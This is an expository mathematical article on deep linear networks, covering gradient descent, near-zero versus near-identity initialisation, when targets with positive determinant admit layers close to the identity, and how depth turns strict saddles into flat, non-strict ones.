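# Deep linear networks: when gradient descent reaches solutions near the identity, and how depth changes the loss

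## Deep linear networks and what it means to start small

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. An ordinary neural network passes an input vector through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear operation such as replacing negative entries by zero. A deep linear network keeps the matrices and drops the activation functions. If the matrices are W_1, ..., W_L, in the order in which they act, the network turns an input x into

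W_L W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1 x.

The depth, L, is the number of matrices. A product of matrices is a matrix, so the network computes one linear map, P = W_L ⋯ W_1, called the end-to-end matrix.

The least-squares formula finds the best single matrix directly, so ten layers are unnecessary. Theorists study the ten-layer version because of how it trains. Its output is linear in x but polynomial in the weights, so adjusting the weights step by step is a nonlinear process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists behaviours that these networks share with practical ones, including slow phases of training with sudden transitions between them and a strong dependence on the initial weights. For linear networks, theorists can often solve the equations of training exactly.

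*Position* (2025) urges researchers to understand layered linear models before they turn to activation functions. This order helps because a phenomenon that already appears in a linear network cannot be caused by activation functions. But a theorem about linear networks may fail once activation functions are added, so researchers have to check whether each result still holds.

### The loss and the ways to lower it

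Training needs examples: inputs x_1, ..., x_m with desired outputs y_1, ..., y_m. The squared loss measures how far the network is from fitting them,

ℓ = (1/2m) Σ ‖P x_i − y_i‖².

Much of the theory first simplifies the inputs by whitening, a linear preprocessing step that makes (1/m) Σ x_i x_iᵀ equal to the identity matrix I. Expanding the square then gives

ℓ = ½‖P − Φ‖² + constant, with Φ = (1/m) Σ y_i x_iᵀ,

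as Arora, Golowich and colleagues (2018) set out in *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Φ is the target matrix, the single matrix with the lowest loss. Without whitening Φ is the ordinary least-squares solution, and errors count for more in directions where the inputs are larger. No choice of weights affects the constant, so it is convenient to drop it and to write the loss as ½‖P − Φ‖².

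A narrow layer limits the rank of P, so a network can reach zero loss for every target only if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. A layer can be compared with the identity only if its matrix is square, so most of what follows concerns d × d layers.

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves each matrix a small way downhill:

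W_j ← W_j − η ∂ℓ/∂W_j, where ∂ℓ/∂W_j = (W_L ⋯ W_{j+1})ᵀ (P − Φ) (W_{j−1} ⋯ W_1)ᵀ.

As the learning rate η shrinks to zero, gradient descent becomes the differential equation dW_j/dt = −∂ℓ/∂W_j, called gradient flow. Gradient flow is easier to analyse, and many results about it carry over to steps of finite size, according to *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024).

The gradient for one layer is the error P − Φ multiplied by all the other layers. If the other layers are small, this layer barely moves, however large the error, and if two or more layers are exactly zero, no layer moves.

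A critical point is a set of weights at which every gradient is zero. It may be a global minimum, or it may be a saddle, which has points of both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close to it. At a strict saddle, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downward in some direction. At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and the decrease in loss appears only in higher-order terms. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), explains that gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles but are not guaranteed to avoid non-strict ones, which often sit on plateaus where training slows so much that a user may stop it too early.

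Cohen and Razin also give a two-line proof that the training problem is non-convex. In a network with two or more layers, the gradient is zero when all weights are zero. If the training loss were convex, this point would be a global minimum. But all-zero weights give P = 0, which is not optimal unless Φ = 0.

### The smallest example: two numbers

When the input, the output and the two layers v and w are all single numbers and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − vw)². Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026) work through this case in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*. The derivatives with respect to v and w are −(1 − vw)w and −(1 − vw)v. Both are zero when vw = 1, where the loss is also zero. These global minima form a hyperbola with two branches, one where v and w are both positive and one where both are negative. The only other critical point is the origin, where the loss is ½.

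The origin is a saddle. A small move to (ε, ε) lowers the loss to ½(1 − ε²)², and one to (ε, −ε) raises it to ½(1 + ε²)². The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the saddle is strict. With a third scalar layer, the loss becomes ½(1 − uvw)², whose second derivatives all vanish at the origin, so the saddle is no longer strict.

Gradient flow keeps v² − w² constant, so each path runs along a fixed curve and the start determines the endpoint. The flow goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), from (2, 0) to about (2.06, 0.49), and from (−0.1, −0.1) to (−1, −1). All three endpoints compute the same function. A path from (0.1, −0.1) converges to the saddle instead, but such starts fill only a line in the plane, so a random draw misses them. A random start near the origin can lead to either branch of solutions. The sign of v + w decides which, and symmetric random weights make both signs equally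 likely.

### One target, infinitely many solutions

The hyperbola is a special case of something general. Take any invertible matrix G of the right size, replace W_1 by GW_1 and replace W_2 by W_2G⁻¹. In the product the two changes cancel,

(W_2G⁻¹)(GW_1) = W_2W_1,

so P stays the same and so does the loss. In effect G changes the basis in which the first layer hands its output to the second. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, put it first in their list of the symmetries of common network components. A network with L layers has L − 1 places to insert such a matrix, and each choice is independent of the rest.

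Wendin and Altafini prove that there are therefore infinitely many global minima, that none of them is isolated, and that the set of them is unbounded. Its dimension is at least the sum of the squares of the hidden widths. For example, three layers of size 100 × 100 hold 30,000 weights, and for an invertible target the global minima form a set of dimension 20,000 in that space. *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) shows that when the layers are square and the target is invertible, changes of basis can turn any factorisation of P into any other, so they account for the whole set.

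These solutions differ in sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which affects whether gradient descent can settle at them. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, consider the simplest change of basis, which multiplies one layer by a number C and divides the next by C. As C grows, the sharpness of the minimum grows without bound. In the two-number example, the sharpness at a minimum is v² + w², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). According to classical theory, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so training can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

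A change of basis G at the start can also alter the path. Wendin and Altafini show that if G is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), gradient flow from the changed weights is the original flow with the same change of basis applied. This does not hold for invertible G in general, so two networks can begin with the same end-to-end matrix and finish at quite different minima. To predict where training ends, one has to know the individual layers at the start, not just their product.

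### Small weights, in two different senses

Training usually begins from small random weights, and Cohen and Razin describe starting near zero as common practice. What "small" means depends on how a layer is written. In the standard form, the trainable numbers are the entries of W_j. In the residual form, W_j = I + A_j, and the trainable numbers are the entries of A_j. The residual form comes from residual networks, a widely used design in which each layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. Hardt and Ma (2018) observe in *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* that a layer whose weights are all zero maps every input to zero in the standard form but leaves it unchanged in the residual form.

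A near-zero start has small random W_j, while a near-identity start has A_j that are zero or small and random. Writers use much the same words for both. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) assumes a small initialisation, meaning small W_j. Hardt and Ma also report initialising the weights of an image classifier near 0, with Gaussian noise, but those weights are inside residual layers, so the network started near the identity.

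We can see how much the two differ when each layer is a single number. The table gives the product of L equal layers. It also gives the factor that multiplies the error in the gradient for any one layer, which is the product of the other L − 1 layers.

| Depth L | Product, layers at 0.1 | Gradient factor | Product, layers at 1.01 | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
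| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 2.70 | 2.68 |

At depth ten, with an error of about 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes each layer by about 10⁻¹⁰ from the near-zero start and by about 0.1 from the near-identity start. If every W_j is exactly zero, the network is at a saddle from which training cannot begin, as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes. If every A_j is zero instead, the gradient for each layer is I − Φ, so training starts immediately unless the target is the identity.

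The bottom row also shows that the product of many near-identity layers can be far from the identity, since a hundred layers of 1.01 multiply to 2.70. To keep the product roughly constant as the depth L grows, equal offsets from 1 have to shrink like 1/L. Random offsets with independent signs partly cancel, and their sum grows only like √L, so they can be as large as 1/√L. Marion and Chizat therefore start each layer at I + (s/√(Ld))N_j, where N_j has independent standard Gaussian entries and s is a fixed number. The choice of scale also matters after the first step. Simon and colleagues describe two infinite-depth limits for residual networks. If each layer's contribution scales like 1/L, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer, and if it scales like 1/√L, the signal diffuses like a random walk. They consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

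### Two questions about the end of training

The first question is whether gradient descent or gradient flow, from a given start, reaches a global minimum, so that P converges to Φ.

If it does, one can go on to ask whether that minimum is identity-like. This means that every layer satisfies

‖W_j − I‖ ≤ C/L

for a constant C that does not depend on the depth. The norm is now the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The idea goes back to Hardt and Ma, who looked for solutions whose layers approach the identity as the network gets deeper. For one network on its own the condition is empty, since some C always works. It has content for a fixed target and growing depth. Suppose the layers are numbers and the target is 2. Giving every layer the value 2^{1/L} solves the problem, with layers at 1.072 for depth 10 and 1.007 for depth 100, and the distance from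 1 never exceeds 1/L. Giving one layer the value 2 and the rest the value 1 also solves it. That solution is not identity-like, because one layer stays at distance 1 however deep the network is.

Neither a near-zero start nor a near-identity start guarantees an identity-like solution. For networks with a single output, Marion and Chizat prove that gradient flow from a suitable near-zero start reaches a global minimum whose layers are almost of rank one. A square matrix of rank one and width at least two sends some unit vector to zero, so its distance from the identity is at least 1. The layers at these minima are therefore far from the identity. From their near-identity start, if the initial loss is not too large, training adds only a matrix of order 1/L to each layer. However, the initial noise, which is of order 1/√L, remains after training. By the strict definition, this solution is therefore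 not identity-like either, even though training moved each layer by no more than the definition allows.

Gradient descent can fail to find an identity-like solution even when one exists. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, prove that gradient descent from the exact identity fails for every symmetric target with a negative eigenvalue. One such target is a half-turn of the plane, Φ = −I. It has an identity-like solution because it is the product of L rotations by 180/L degrees, each within π/L of the identity. But when gradient descent starts at the identity and takes small steps, every layer remains a positive multiple of I, and so does the product. The loss therefore falls from 4 towards 1 but never below 1.

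## Which targets have solutions near the identity

For square layers of a fixed width, a target has identity-like solutions exactly when its determinant is positive. The determinant of a matrix is the factor by which it scales volumes, with a minus sign if the matrix turns shapes into their mirror images. In the plane, the half-turn −I has identity-like solutions because its determinant is 1, but a mirror reflection has none because its determinant is −1.

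### The existence theorem

Hardt and Ma proved the positive half of this statement. Their bound depends on the singular values of Φ, the factors by which Φ stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions. With σ_max and σ_min for the largest and smallest of them, let

γ = max(|log σ_max|, |log σ_min|),

where the logarithms are natural. A pure rotation has γ = 0. If det Φ > 0 and L ≥ 3γ, there is a global minimum in which every layer satisfies

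‖W_j − I‖ ≤ (4π + 3γ)/L.

The constant C in the definition of an identity-like solution can be 4π + 3γ, where the 4π (about 12.6) comes from the rotation in Φ and the 3γ comes from the stretching. The 2016 version of the paper stated the result for every linear map, although its proof assumed the determinant was positive. The 2018 version includes this condition.

The constant stays small even for badly conditioned targets because it depends on the singular values only through their logarithms. Multiplying all outputs by a suitable number centres the singular values around 1, which makes γ half the logarithm of σ_max/σ_min. If that ratio is a million, γ is about 6.9 and the constant is about 33, so a network of 100 layers can fit the target with every layer within 0.33 of the identity.

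At a fixed depth, the layers' distance from the identity must grow with γ. If every layer lies within ε of the identity, the network cannot stretch any vector by more than a factor of (1 + ε)^L. Matching a target whose largest singular value is σ_max therefore requires ε to be at least σ_max^{1/L} − 1, which is roughly (log σ_max)/L for a deep network. The same argument applies to shrinking and σ_min.

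The idea does not depend on linearity. *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions* (2018) proves a counterpart for smooth invertible nonlinear maps.

### Roots and small rotations

The proof is short when Φ is symmetric and all its eigenvalues z_i are positive. Such a matrix only stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes. Let every layer be the L-th root of Φ, the matrix with the same axes and the factors z_i^{1/L}. The product of L such layers is Φ. Each factor is close to 1, because

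|z_i^{1/L} − 1| = |e^{(log z_i)/L} − 1| ≤ 3|log z_i|/L ≤ 3γ/L.

The first inequality holds because |e^x − 1| ≤ 3|x| whenever |x| ≤ 1, and the condition L ≥ 3γ keeps the exponent in that range.

Setting every layer to an L-th root of Φ does not always give a solution near the identity. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(−1, −2) has determinant 2. Any real L-th root of it must also be diagonal, with an L-th root of −1 as its first entry. For even L, −1 has no real L-th root, and for odd L the only one is −1, which is far from 1. Hardt and Ma remark that the proof would be much easier with complex matrices, where −1 has an L-th root close to 1. With real matrices, the proof has to treat the rotation and the stretching separately.

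Hardt and Ma separate them with the singular value decomposition,

Φ = U K Vᵀ,

where K is diagonal and contains the singular values, and U and V are orthogonal. If det Φ is positive, U and V have determinants of the same sign. When both are −1, reversing one column of U and the matching column of V makes both determinants 1 and leaves the product unchanged. U and V are then rotations.

In suitable perpendicular axes, a rotation of d-dimensional space splits into rotations of separate planes, directions that stay fixed and directions that reverse. Because the determinant is 1, the number of reversed directions is even, so they can be grouped in pairs. Reversing two perpendicular directions is a half-turn of the plane they span. The proof needs the positive determinant for this pairing.

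A rotation of a plane by an angle θ is the product of q rotations by θ/q, each within π/q of the identity if θ is at most a half-turn. The proof handles the ordinary plane rotations first and the paired reversals afterwards, so it uses 2q layers for U and another 2q for V. It gives the remaining p = L − 4q layers to K, each of them a p-th root of K and within 3γ/p of the identity. The two distances are equal when

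q = πL/(4π + 3γ) and p = 3γL/(4π + 3γ),

and both are then (4π + 3γ)/L. These values of p and q need not be whole numbers. Rounding them changes the bound by a small constant factor.

The authors made no attempt to find the best constant, and a different arrangement of the same ingredients improves it. Combine the two rotations into one by writing Φ = QS, with Q = UVᵀ and S = VKVᵀ. Here Q is a rotation and S is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Let Q^{1/L} be the rotation that turns each plane by 1/L of its full angle, and set

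W_j = Q^{j/L} S^{1/L} Q^{−(j−1)/L}.

In the product, the powers of Q between neighbouring copies of S^{1/L} cancel. The first two layers multiply to Q^{2/L}S^{2/L}, and all L layers multiply to QS = Φ. Each layer is a small stretch along rotated axes followed by a small rotation, so its distance from the identity is at most the stretch's distance plus the rotation's. For L ≥ γ that sum is at most (π + 3γ)/L, and no rounding is necessary. For diag(−1, −2), the recipe combines a half-turn with a stretch by 2 along one axis.

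### Why a negative determinant rules it out

A layer I + A within distance 1 of the identity, meaning ‖A‖ < 1, has a positive determinant. As t decreases from 1 to 0, the matrix I + tA changes continuously from the layer to the identity. For any nonzero vector x, tAx is shorter than x, so x + tAx is never zero. The determinant of I + tA is therefore never zero either. Since it varies continuously and equals 1 at t = 0, it must be positive at t = 1.

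Any layer within distance 1 of the identity has a positive determinant. If every layer is that close, the end-to-end matrix also has a positive determinant, because the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants. The layers of an identity-like solution are all that close once L exceeds C, so a target with a zero or negative determinant has no identity-like solution.

The two excluded cases differ in how close a network can come to the target. If Φ has a singular value of zero, replacing the zero with a small δ gives a matrix with a loss of ½δ², and choosing the right sign for δ makes the determinant positive. With δ = 0.01 and 100 layers, each layer contributes a factor of 0.955 and the loss is 0.00005.

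If the target Φ has a negative determinant and every layer stays within distance 1 of the identity, the loss is at least ½σ_min² at any depth, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of Φ. Such layers have positive determinants, so their product does too. The straight line from this product to Φ therefore crosses a matrix with determinant zero, and every such matrix is at least σ_min away from Φ.

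Targets with no solution near the identity can still be represented if one layer is allowed to be far from it. For the reflection diag(1, −1), one layer can be diag(1, −0.1), at distance 1.1 from the identity, while the other layers together multiply the second coordinate by 10. At depth 100, those 99 layers can each be within 0.024 of the identity. The first layer's distance can be made arbitrarily close to 1 if the other layers stretch more, but it cannot reach 1.

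### Four targets in the plane

The table applies all this to four 2 × 2 targets. The distances are those of the constructions above, with equal layers.

| Target | Determinant | Each layer | Distance from I, L = 10 | Distance from I, L = 100 | Bound (4π + 3γ)/L at L = 10 and L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1/4) | 1 | diag(4^{1/L}, 4^{−1/L}) | 0.149 | 0.0140 | 1.67 and 0.167 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | Rotation by 90/L degrees | 0.157 | 0.0157 | 1.26 and 0.126 |
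| −I | 1 | Rotation by 180/L degrees | 0.313 | 0.0314 | 1.26 and 0.126 |
| diag(1, −1) | −1 | No identity-like choice | More than 1 in some layer | More than 1 in some layer | Does not apply |

For diag(4, 1/4), the largest distance between a layer and the identity is 4^{1/L} − 1. No other choice of layers makes it smaller, because their product must stretch some vector by a factor of 4.

The rotations are also close to optimal. A layer within ε of the identity can turn a vector by at most arcsin ε. If ten layers turn a vector by 180 degrees, at least one of them must turn it by at least 18 degrees. That layer must be at least 0.309 from the identity, and the construction keeps every layer within 0.313.

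In these examples the general bound is between 4 and 12 times too large. At depth ten it exceeds 1, so it does not guarantee that the layers are invertible.

The two symmetric targets with negative eigenvalues, −I and diag(1, −1), have the same singular values, so stretching makes neither harder to fit than the other. They differ only in that −I reverses two directions and diag(1, −1) reverses one. In three dimensions, −I reverses three directions and has determinant −1, so, like diag(1, −1), it has no solution near the identity.

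### Extra dimensions and free end matrices

Wider hidden layers remove the obstruction. Hardt and Ma add a dimension to a target with a negative determinant. For the reflection diag(1, −1), we can append a zero to every input and use the target diag(1, −1, −1), which has determinant 1 and is a half-turn of three-dimensional space around the first axis. The half-turn mirrors a flat shape by turning it over, like a sheet of paper. Each of the L layers rotates its input by 180/L degrees, and the network discards the third coordinate of the output.

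The same method works for targets with determinant zero if there are enough extra dimensions. For example, if the target is a single number c between −1 and 1 and the layers have width two, rotating (x, 0) by the angle whose cosine is c gives cx as the first coordinate. The target −1 needs a half-turn and the target 0 needs a quarter-turn. Splitting the rotation equally among the L layers keeps each layer within π/L of the identity. For a d × d target with σ_max ≤ 1, d extra dimensions are enough.

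Zou, Long and Gu (2020), in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, study networks with a fixed input matrix before the square layers and a fixed output matrix after them. In one of their designs, the input matrix copies the d input coordinates into one part of the hidden vector, and the output matrix takes k coordinates from a separate part and multiplies them by a number α, so the hidden width must be at least d + k.

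This design has a simple solution with square layers near the identity. Each layer keeps both parts of the hidden vector and adds Φ/(αL) times the input part to the output part. The input part never changes, so after L layers the output part holds Φx/α, which the output matrix maps to Φx. Every layer has determinant 1 and is at distance σ_max/(αL) from the identity. The construction also works when Φ is singular, reverses orientation or is not square. For diag(1, −1) with α = 1, the distance is 0.1 at depth ten, which is less than the distance required for the 90-degree rotation in any 2 × 2 network of that depth.

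If the output matrix can take any value, even a network without extra width can represent any target Φ by setting the output matrix to Φ and every other layer to the identity. In *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, Wu, Wang and Ma (2019) train such a network starting with the output matrix at zero and the other layers at the identity. They prove that gradient flow then reaches every target, whatever its determinant, and that the loss falls at least as fast as e^{−2t}.

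In their solutions, several layers contribute to fitting the target. With two scalar layers and target −1, gradient flow from (1, 0) ends at about (1.27, −0.79). The output layer becomes negative, and the other layer stays positive.

### Many identity-like solutions for one target

Identity-like solutions are never unique once the layers have two or more dimensions. A rotation by 90 degrees is also a rotation by 270 degrees the other way, or by 450 degrees in the original direction. Dividing each of these into 100 equal steps gives layers at distances 0.0157, 0.0471 and 0.0785 from the identity. All three solutions are identity-like because their distances shrink like 1/L as the depth L grows. The constant C increases with the number of turns, so any fixed C allows only finitely many of these equal-step solutions. For −I, rotating in either direction gives layers at the same distance from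 the identity, so neither direction is the natural choice.

The target −I also has continuous families of solutions near the identity. If R is the rotation by 180/L degrees and M is any invertible matrix, L layers equal to MRM⁻¹ multiply to M(−I)M⁻¹, which is −I. With M = diag(2, 1), the signal moves along an ellipse instead of a circle, and at depth 100 each layer is about 0.063 from the identity. More generally, as in any deep linear network, one can insert a change of basis between every pair of layers. The layers stay within a constant divided by L of the identity if the change of basis varies slowly with depth and returns to the identity at both ends.

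A penalty on the size of the layers distinguishes between these solutions. *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks* (2017) studies this in the limit of infinitely many layers, where the signal x follows dx/dt = A_t x and t is depth in the network. For a rotation by 90 degrees, the paper finds several critical points of the penalised problem, including saddles and local minima that are not global. Among the computed solutions, the one that starts from the direct quarter-turn has the lowest value of the penalised objective.

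Equal layers do not always minimize the squared Frobenius norm of A_t integrated over a total depth of 1. The paper's example is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, π/2), which combines a quarter-turn with a shear. For this target, the smallest integral with a constant A_t is about 3.76, while an A_t whose axes rotate as t increases gives π²/4, or about 2.47.

### Existence does not imply that training succeeds

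The existence theorem compares sets of weights and does not depend on gradient descent's starting point, learning rate or path. Hardt and Ma also prove a lower bound on the gradient near the identity, but they note that it helps only if training stays in the region where the bound holds. Bartlett and colleagues prove that gradient descent fails on some targets that have a positive determinant and well-behaved singular values, so the existence theorem covers these targets. Some of these failures occur even when the algorithm penalises distance from the identity.

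Extra width does not automatically help either. Zou and colleagues generated 1,000 random inputs with ten coordinates and set each output to −x plus a little noise. The target is therefore close to −I in ten dimensions. This is a half-turn in each of five separate planes, so solutions near the identity exist even at width ten. They trained networks with ten hidden layers of width 40 or 200, starting every hidden layer at the identity.

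When the input matrix wrote to the first ten hidden coordinates and the output matrix read from the same ten, gradient descent got stuck at both widths. The other coordinates stayed zero throughout training, so the network behaved as if it had width ten. When the output matrix read from a different ten coordinates, or when both end matrices were random, gradient descent converged.

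## Critical points of the loss and how depth changes them

Gradient descent can come to rest only at a critical point, which may not be a solution near the identity. In a deep linear network with squared loss, every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle, so no local minimum has a higher loss than the global one. This holds at any depth, but with three or more layers, some saddles are so flat that the second derivatives do not reveal a direction in which the loss decreases.

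### Every local minimum is global

Baldi and Hornik proved the result for two layers in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989). Kawaguchi extended it to any depth and any widths in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). Laurent and von Brecht (2018) generalized it from the squared loss to any convex differentiable loss. Wendin and Altafini point out that this version requires a network without bottlenecks, meaning that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output.

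The proofs also differ in what they assume about the data. According to Lejay and colleagues, earlier proofs for the squared loss relied on conditions such as an output matrix of full rank or distinct singular values. Their own proof allows bottlenecks and assumes only that the input data have full column rank, meaning that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others across the training set. They construct a path of end-to-end matrices from any saddle to a global minimum, along which the loss falls. They then assert, without a construction, that the layers can follow this path.

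For square layers, a short argument avoids that step. Write E = P − Φ for the error and assume whitened data. Take two layers first, and suppose that the weights are at a local minimum. Both gradients are zero, so

W_2ᵀE = 0 and EW_1ᵀ = 0.

If W_2 is invertible, the first equation gives E = 0 and the minimum is global. Otherwise, W_2n = 0 for some nonzero vector n. We can then replace W_1 with W_1 + εnvᵀ, where v is any vector and ε is a small nonzero number, without changing P or the loss, because W_2n = 0. A point close enough to a local minimum, with the same loss, is also a local minimum, so its gradients are zero and E(W_1 + εnvᵀ)ᵀ = 0. Subtracting EW_1ᵀ = 0 and dividing by ε gives Evnᵀ = 0, so Ev = 0. Since v was arbitrary, E = 0.

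With more layers, the gradient for W_1 again gives E = 0 if W_L ⋯ W_2 is invertible. If it is not, go down from the output to the first singular layer, W_k. For every j below k, the product of the layers above W_j sends some nonzero vector n_j to zero, so adding εn_jv_jᵀ to W_j leaves P unchanged. The gradient for W_k must stay zero under all these changes. As the layers above W_k are invertible, this means that

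E(W′_{k−1} ⋯ W′_1)ᵀ = 0,

where the primes mark the changed layers. The left side is a polynomial in ε, so each of its coefficients is zero. Choosing v_j = n_{j−1} for every j above 1 makes the highest coefficient a nonzero multiple of Ev_1n_{k−1}ᵀ. So Ev_1 = 0 for every v_1, and E = 0.

This argument uses E only as the derivative of the loss with respect to P, so it works for any convex differentiable loss and any data. It does not apply at saddles, where a nearby point with the same loss can have a nonzero gradient. For example, the loss ½(1 − vw)² has a saddle at v = w = 0. Changing v to 0.1 keeps the loss at ½ but changes the derivative with respect to w from 0 to −0.1.

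Showing that the remaining critical points are saddles also requires ruling out local maxima, which Lejay and colleagues do by scaling. If P is not zero, multiplying all layers by a common factor moves P along a ray, on which the loss is an upward-opening parabola in the size of P and so has no local maximum. If P is zero, small changes to the layers can turn P into δM or −δM for some nonzero matrix M, and at least one of these raises the loss.

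### What the network computes at a saddle

For whitened data, the gradients of the first and last layers determine which end-to-end matrices can occur at a critical point. Multiplying the first gradient by W_1ᵀ from the left and the last by W_Lᵀ from the right gives

PᵀE = 0 and EPᵀ = 0.

The target Φ is P − E, where the columns of P are perpendicular to those of E, and likewise for the rows. The singular value decomposition of Φ therefore combines those of P and −E. At a saddle, the network has learned some of the target's singular values and their directions exactly, and the rest not at all. The loss is half the sum of the squares of the missing singular values. Lejay and colleagues show that, without whitening, P is the best linear prediction followed by an orthogonal projection onto a suitable subspace.

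Take the target diag(3, 1) and layers of size 2 × 2. The end-to-end matrix at a critical point is one of four:

- the zero matrix, with loss 5
- diag(0, 1), with loss 4.5
- diag(3, 0), with loss 0.5
- diag(3, 1), with loss 0

A target with ten distinct nonzero singular values has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such matrices, and only one is a global minimum. Infinitely many settings of the layers produce each matrix.

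If the target is invertible and the layers are square, at least two layers are singular at every saddle. Suppose every layer except possibly W_j were invertible. The gradient for W_j is the error multiplied on both sides by the other layers, so it could be zero only if the error were zero.

### What the third layer adds

In two-layer linear networks, every saddle is strict. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) uses this fact and the absence of bad local minima to derive that gradient descent converges in these networks.

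With three or more layers, both strict and non-strict saddles occur. *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2024) classifies the critical points. For example, when the target is diag(3, 1), the saddles with P = diag(0, 1) are points where the network has learned the small singular value but not the large one. They are strict at any depth, because rotating the learned direction towards the missing one lowers the loss at second order. After a rotation by an angle θ, the loss is 4.5 − 4 sin²θ.

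At P = diag(3, 0), whether the saddle is strict depends on the individual layers, even though the network's function and loss depend only on their product. Suppose W_1 = diag(3, 0), W_2 = I and W_3 = diag(1, 0). Replacing the two zeros by ε gives a loss of ½(1 − ε²)², which decreases at second order, so the saddle is strict. If all three layers instead equal diag(3^{1/3}, 0), three zeros have to change together, and the loss becomes ½(1 − ε³)², with no second-order decrease. No other direction gives a second-order decrease either, so this saddle is non-strict.

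The purest case is a network of L numbers with target 1, whose loss is ½(1 − w_1 ⋯ w_L)². If exactly two weights are zero, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. If three or more are zero, the Hessian vanishes altogether. At the origin all L weights are zero, and every derivative of order 1 to L − 1 vanishes. When all weights have the same value w, the loss is

½(1 − w^L)² = ½ − w^L + ½w^{2L}.

The table shows how the plateau around the origin widens.

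| Depth L | Order of the first nonzero derivative at the origin | Common weight w at which the loss is 1% below ½ | Size of the gradient for each weight at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

At depth 100, the plateau extends so close to the solution at w = 1 that a network whose weights are all 0.9 is still on it.

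Gradient flow can converge to a non-strict saddle. If three scalar weights all start at −0.1, their product is negative and must pass through zero to reach 1. All three weights reach zero together, and training ends there. If the three starting sizes differ, even slightly, the smallest weight reaches zero first and changes sign. The product then becomes positive, and training continues to a global minimum. In this example, training from a random start avoids the saddle, although it may spend a long time near it.

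### The region around the identity

Singular layers are at distance 1 or more from the identity. Hardt and Ma prove that if every A_j = W_j − I has norm at most some τ < 1, every critical point is a global minimum, so there are no saddles in this region.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the gradient. A layer with ‖A_j‖ ≤ τ never shrinks a vector to less than 1 − τ times its length. The gradient for one layer is the error multiplied by the other L − 1 layers, so its norm is at least (1 − τ)^{L−1}‖E‖. Squaring this and adding up the L layers gives, for the loss ℓ = ½‖P − Φ‖²,

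‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2L(1 − τ)^{2L−2} ℓ.

If the data are not whitened, the bound also contains the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇ℓ‖², so the bound implies that the loss shrinks exponentially in time as long as the weights stay in the region. This is called a linear rate in optimisation.

The bound's usefulness depends on how τ changes with depth. The table gives the factor 2L(1 − τ)^{2L−2} for a region of fixed size and for two regions that shrink like 1/L.

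| Depth L | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1/L | τ = π/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 27 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 271 | 3.7 |

A better proof could not avoid the collapse in the first column, because the inequality is an equality when every layer is 0.9I. A hundred such layers multiply to about 0.00003I, which puts the network on the plateau around zero even though each layer is within 0.1 of the identity. If τ = C/L instead, the factor approaches 2Le^{−2C}, which grows with depth. The region τ = π/L is large enough to contain the solution for the half-turn. The general existence theorem has a much larger constant, C = 4π + 3γ, for which e^{−2C} is at most about 10⁻¹¹, so the bound guarantees hardly any progress there at practical depths.

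When gradient descent from the identity fails on the half-turn Φ = −I, the layers shrink towards zero. As they approach the edge of the region, at distance 1 from the identity, the lower bound tends to zero.

The results above apply to layers that each have their own identity connection, or shortcut. Practical residual networks usually put one shortcut around two or three layers, so a block with n layers computes x + W_n ⋯ W_1x. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2016), in *Demystifying ResNet*, computed the Hessian of such networks with all weights at zero. For three or more layers per shortcut, the Hessian vanishes. For example, a single block with scalar weights a, b and c needs 1 + abc = 2 to reach the target 2. Its loss is therefore ½(1 − abc)², the same as for three plain layers with target 1, and has no quadratic terms in the weights. With two layers per shortcut, the all-zero point is a strict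 saddle except in degenerate cases.

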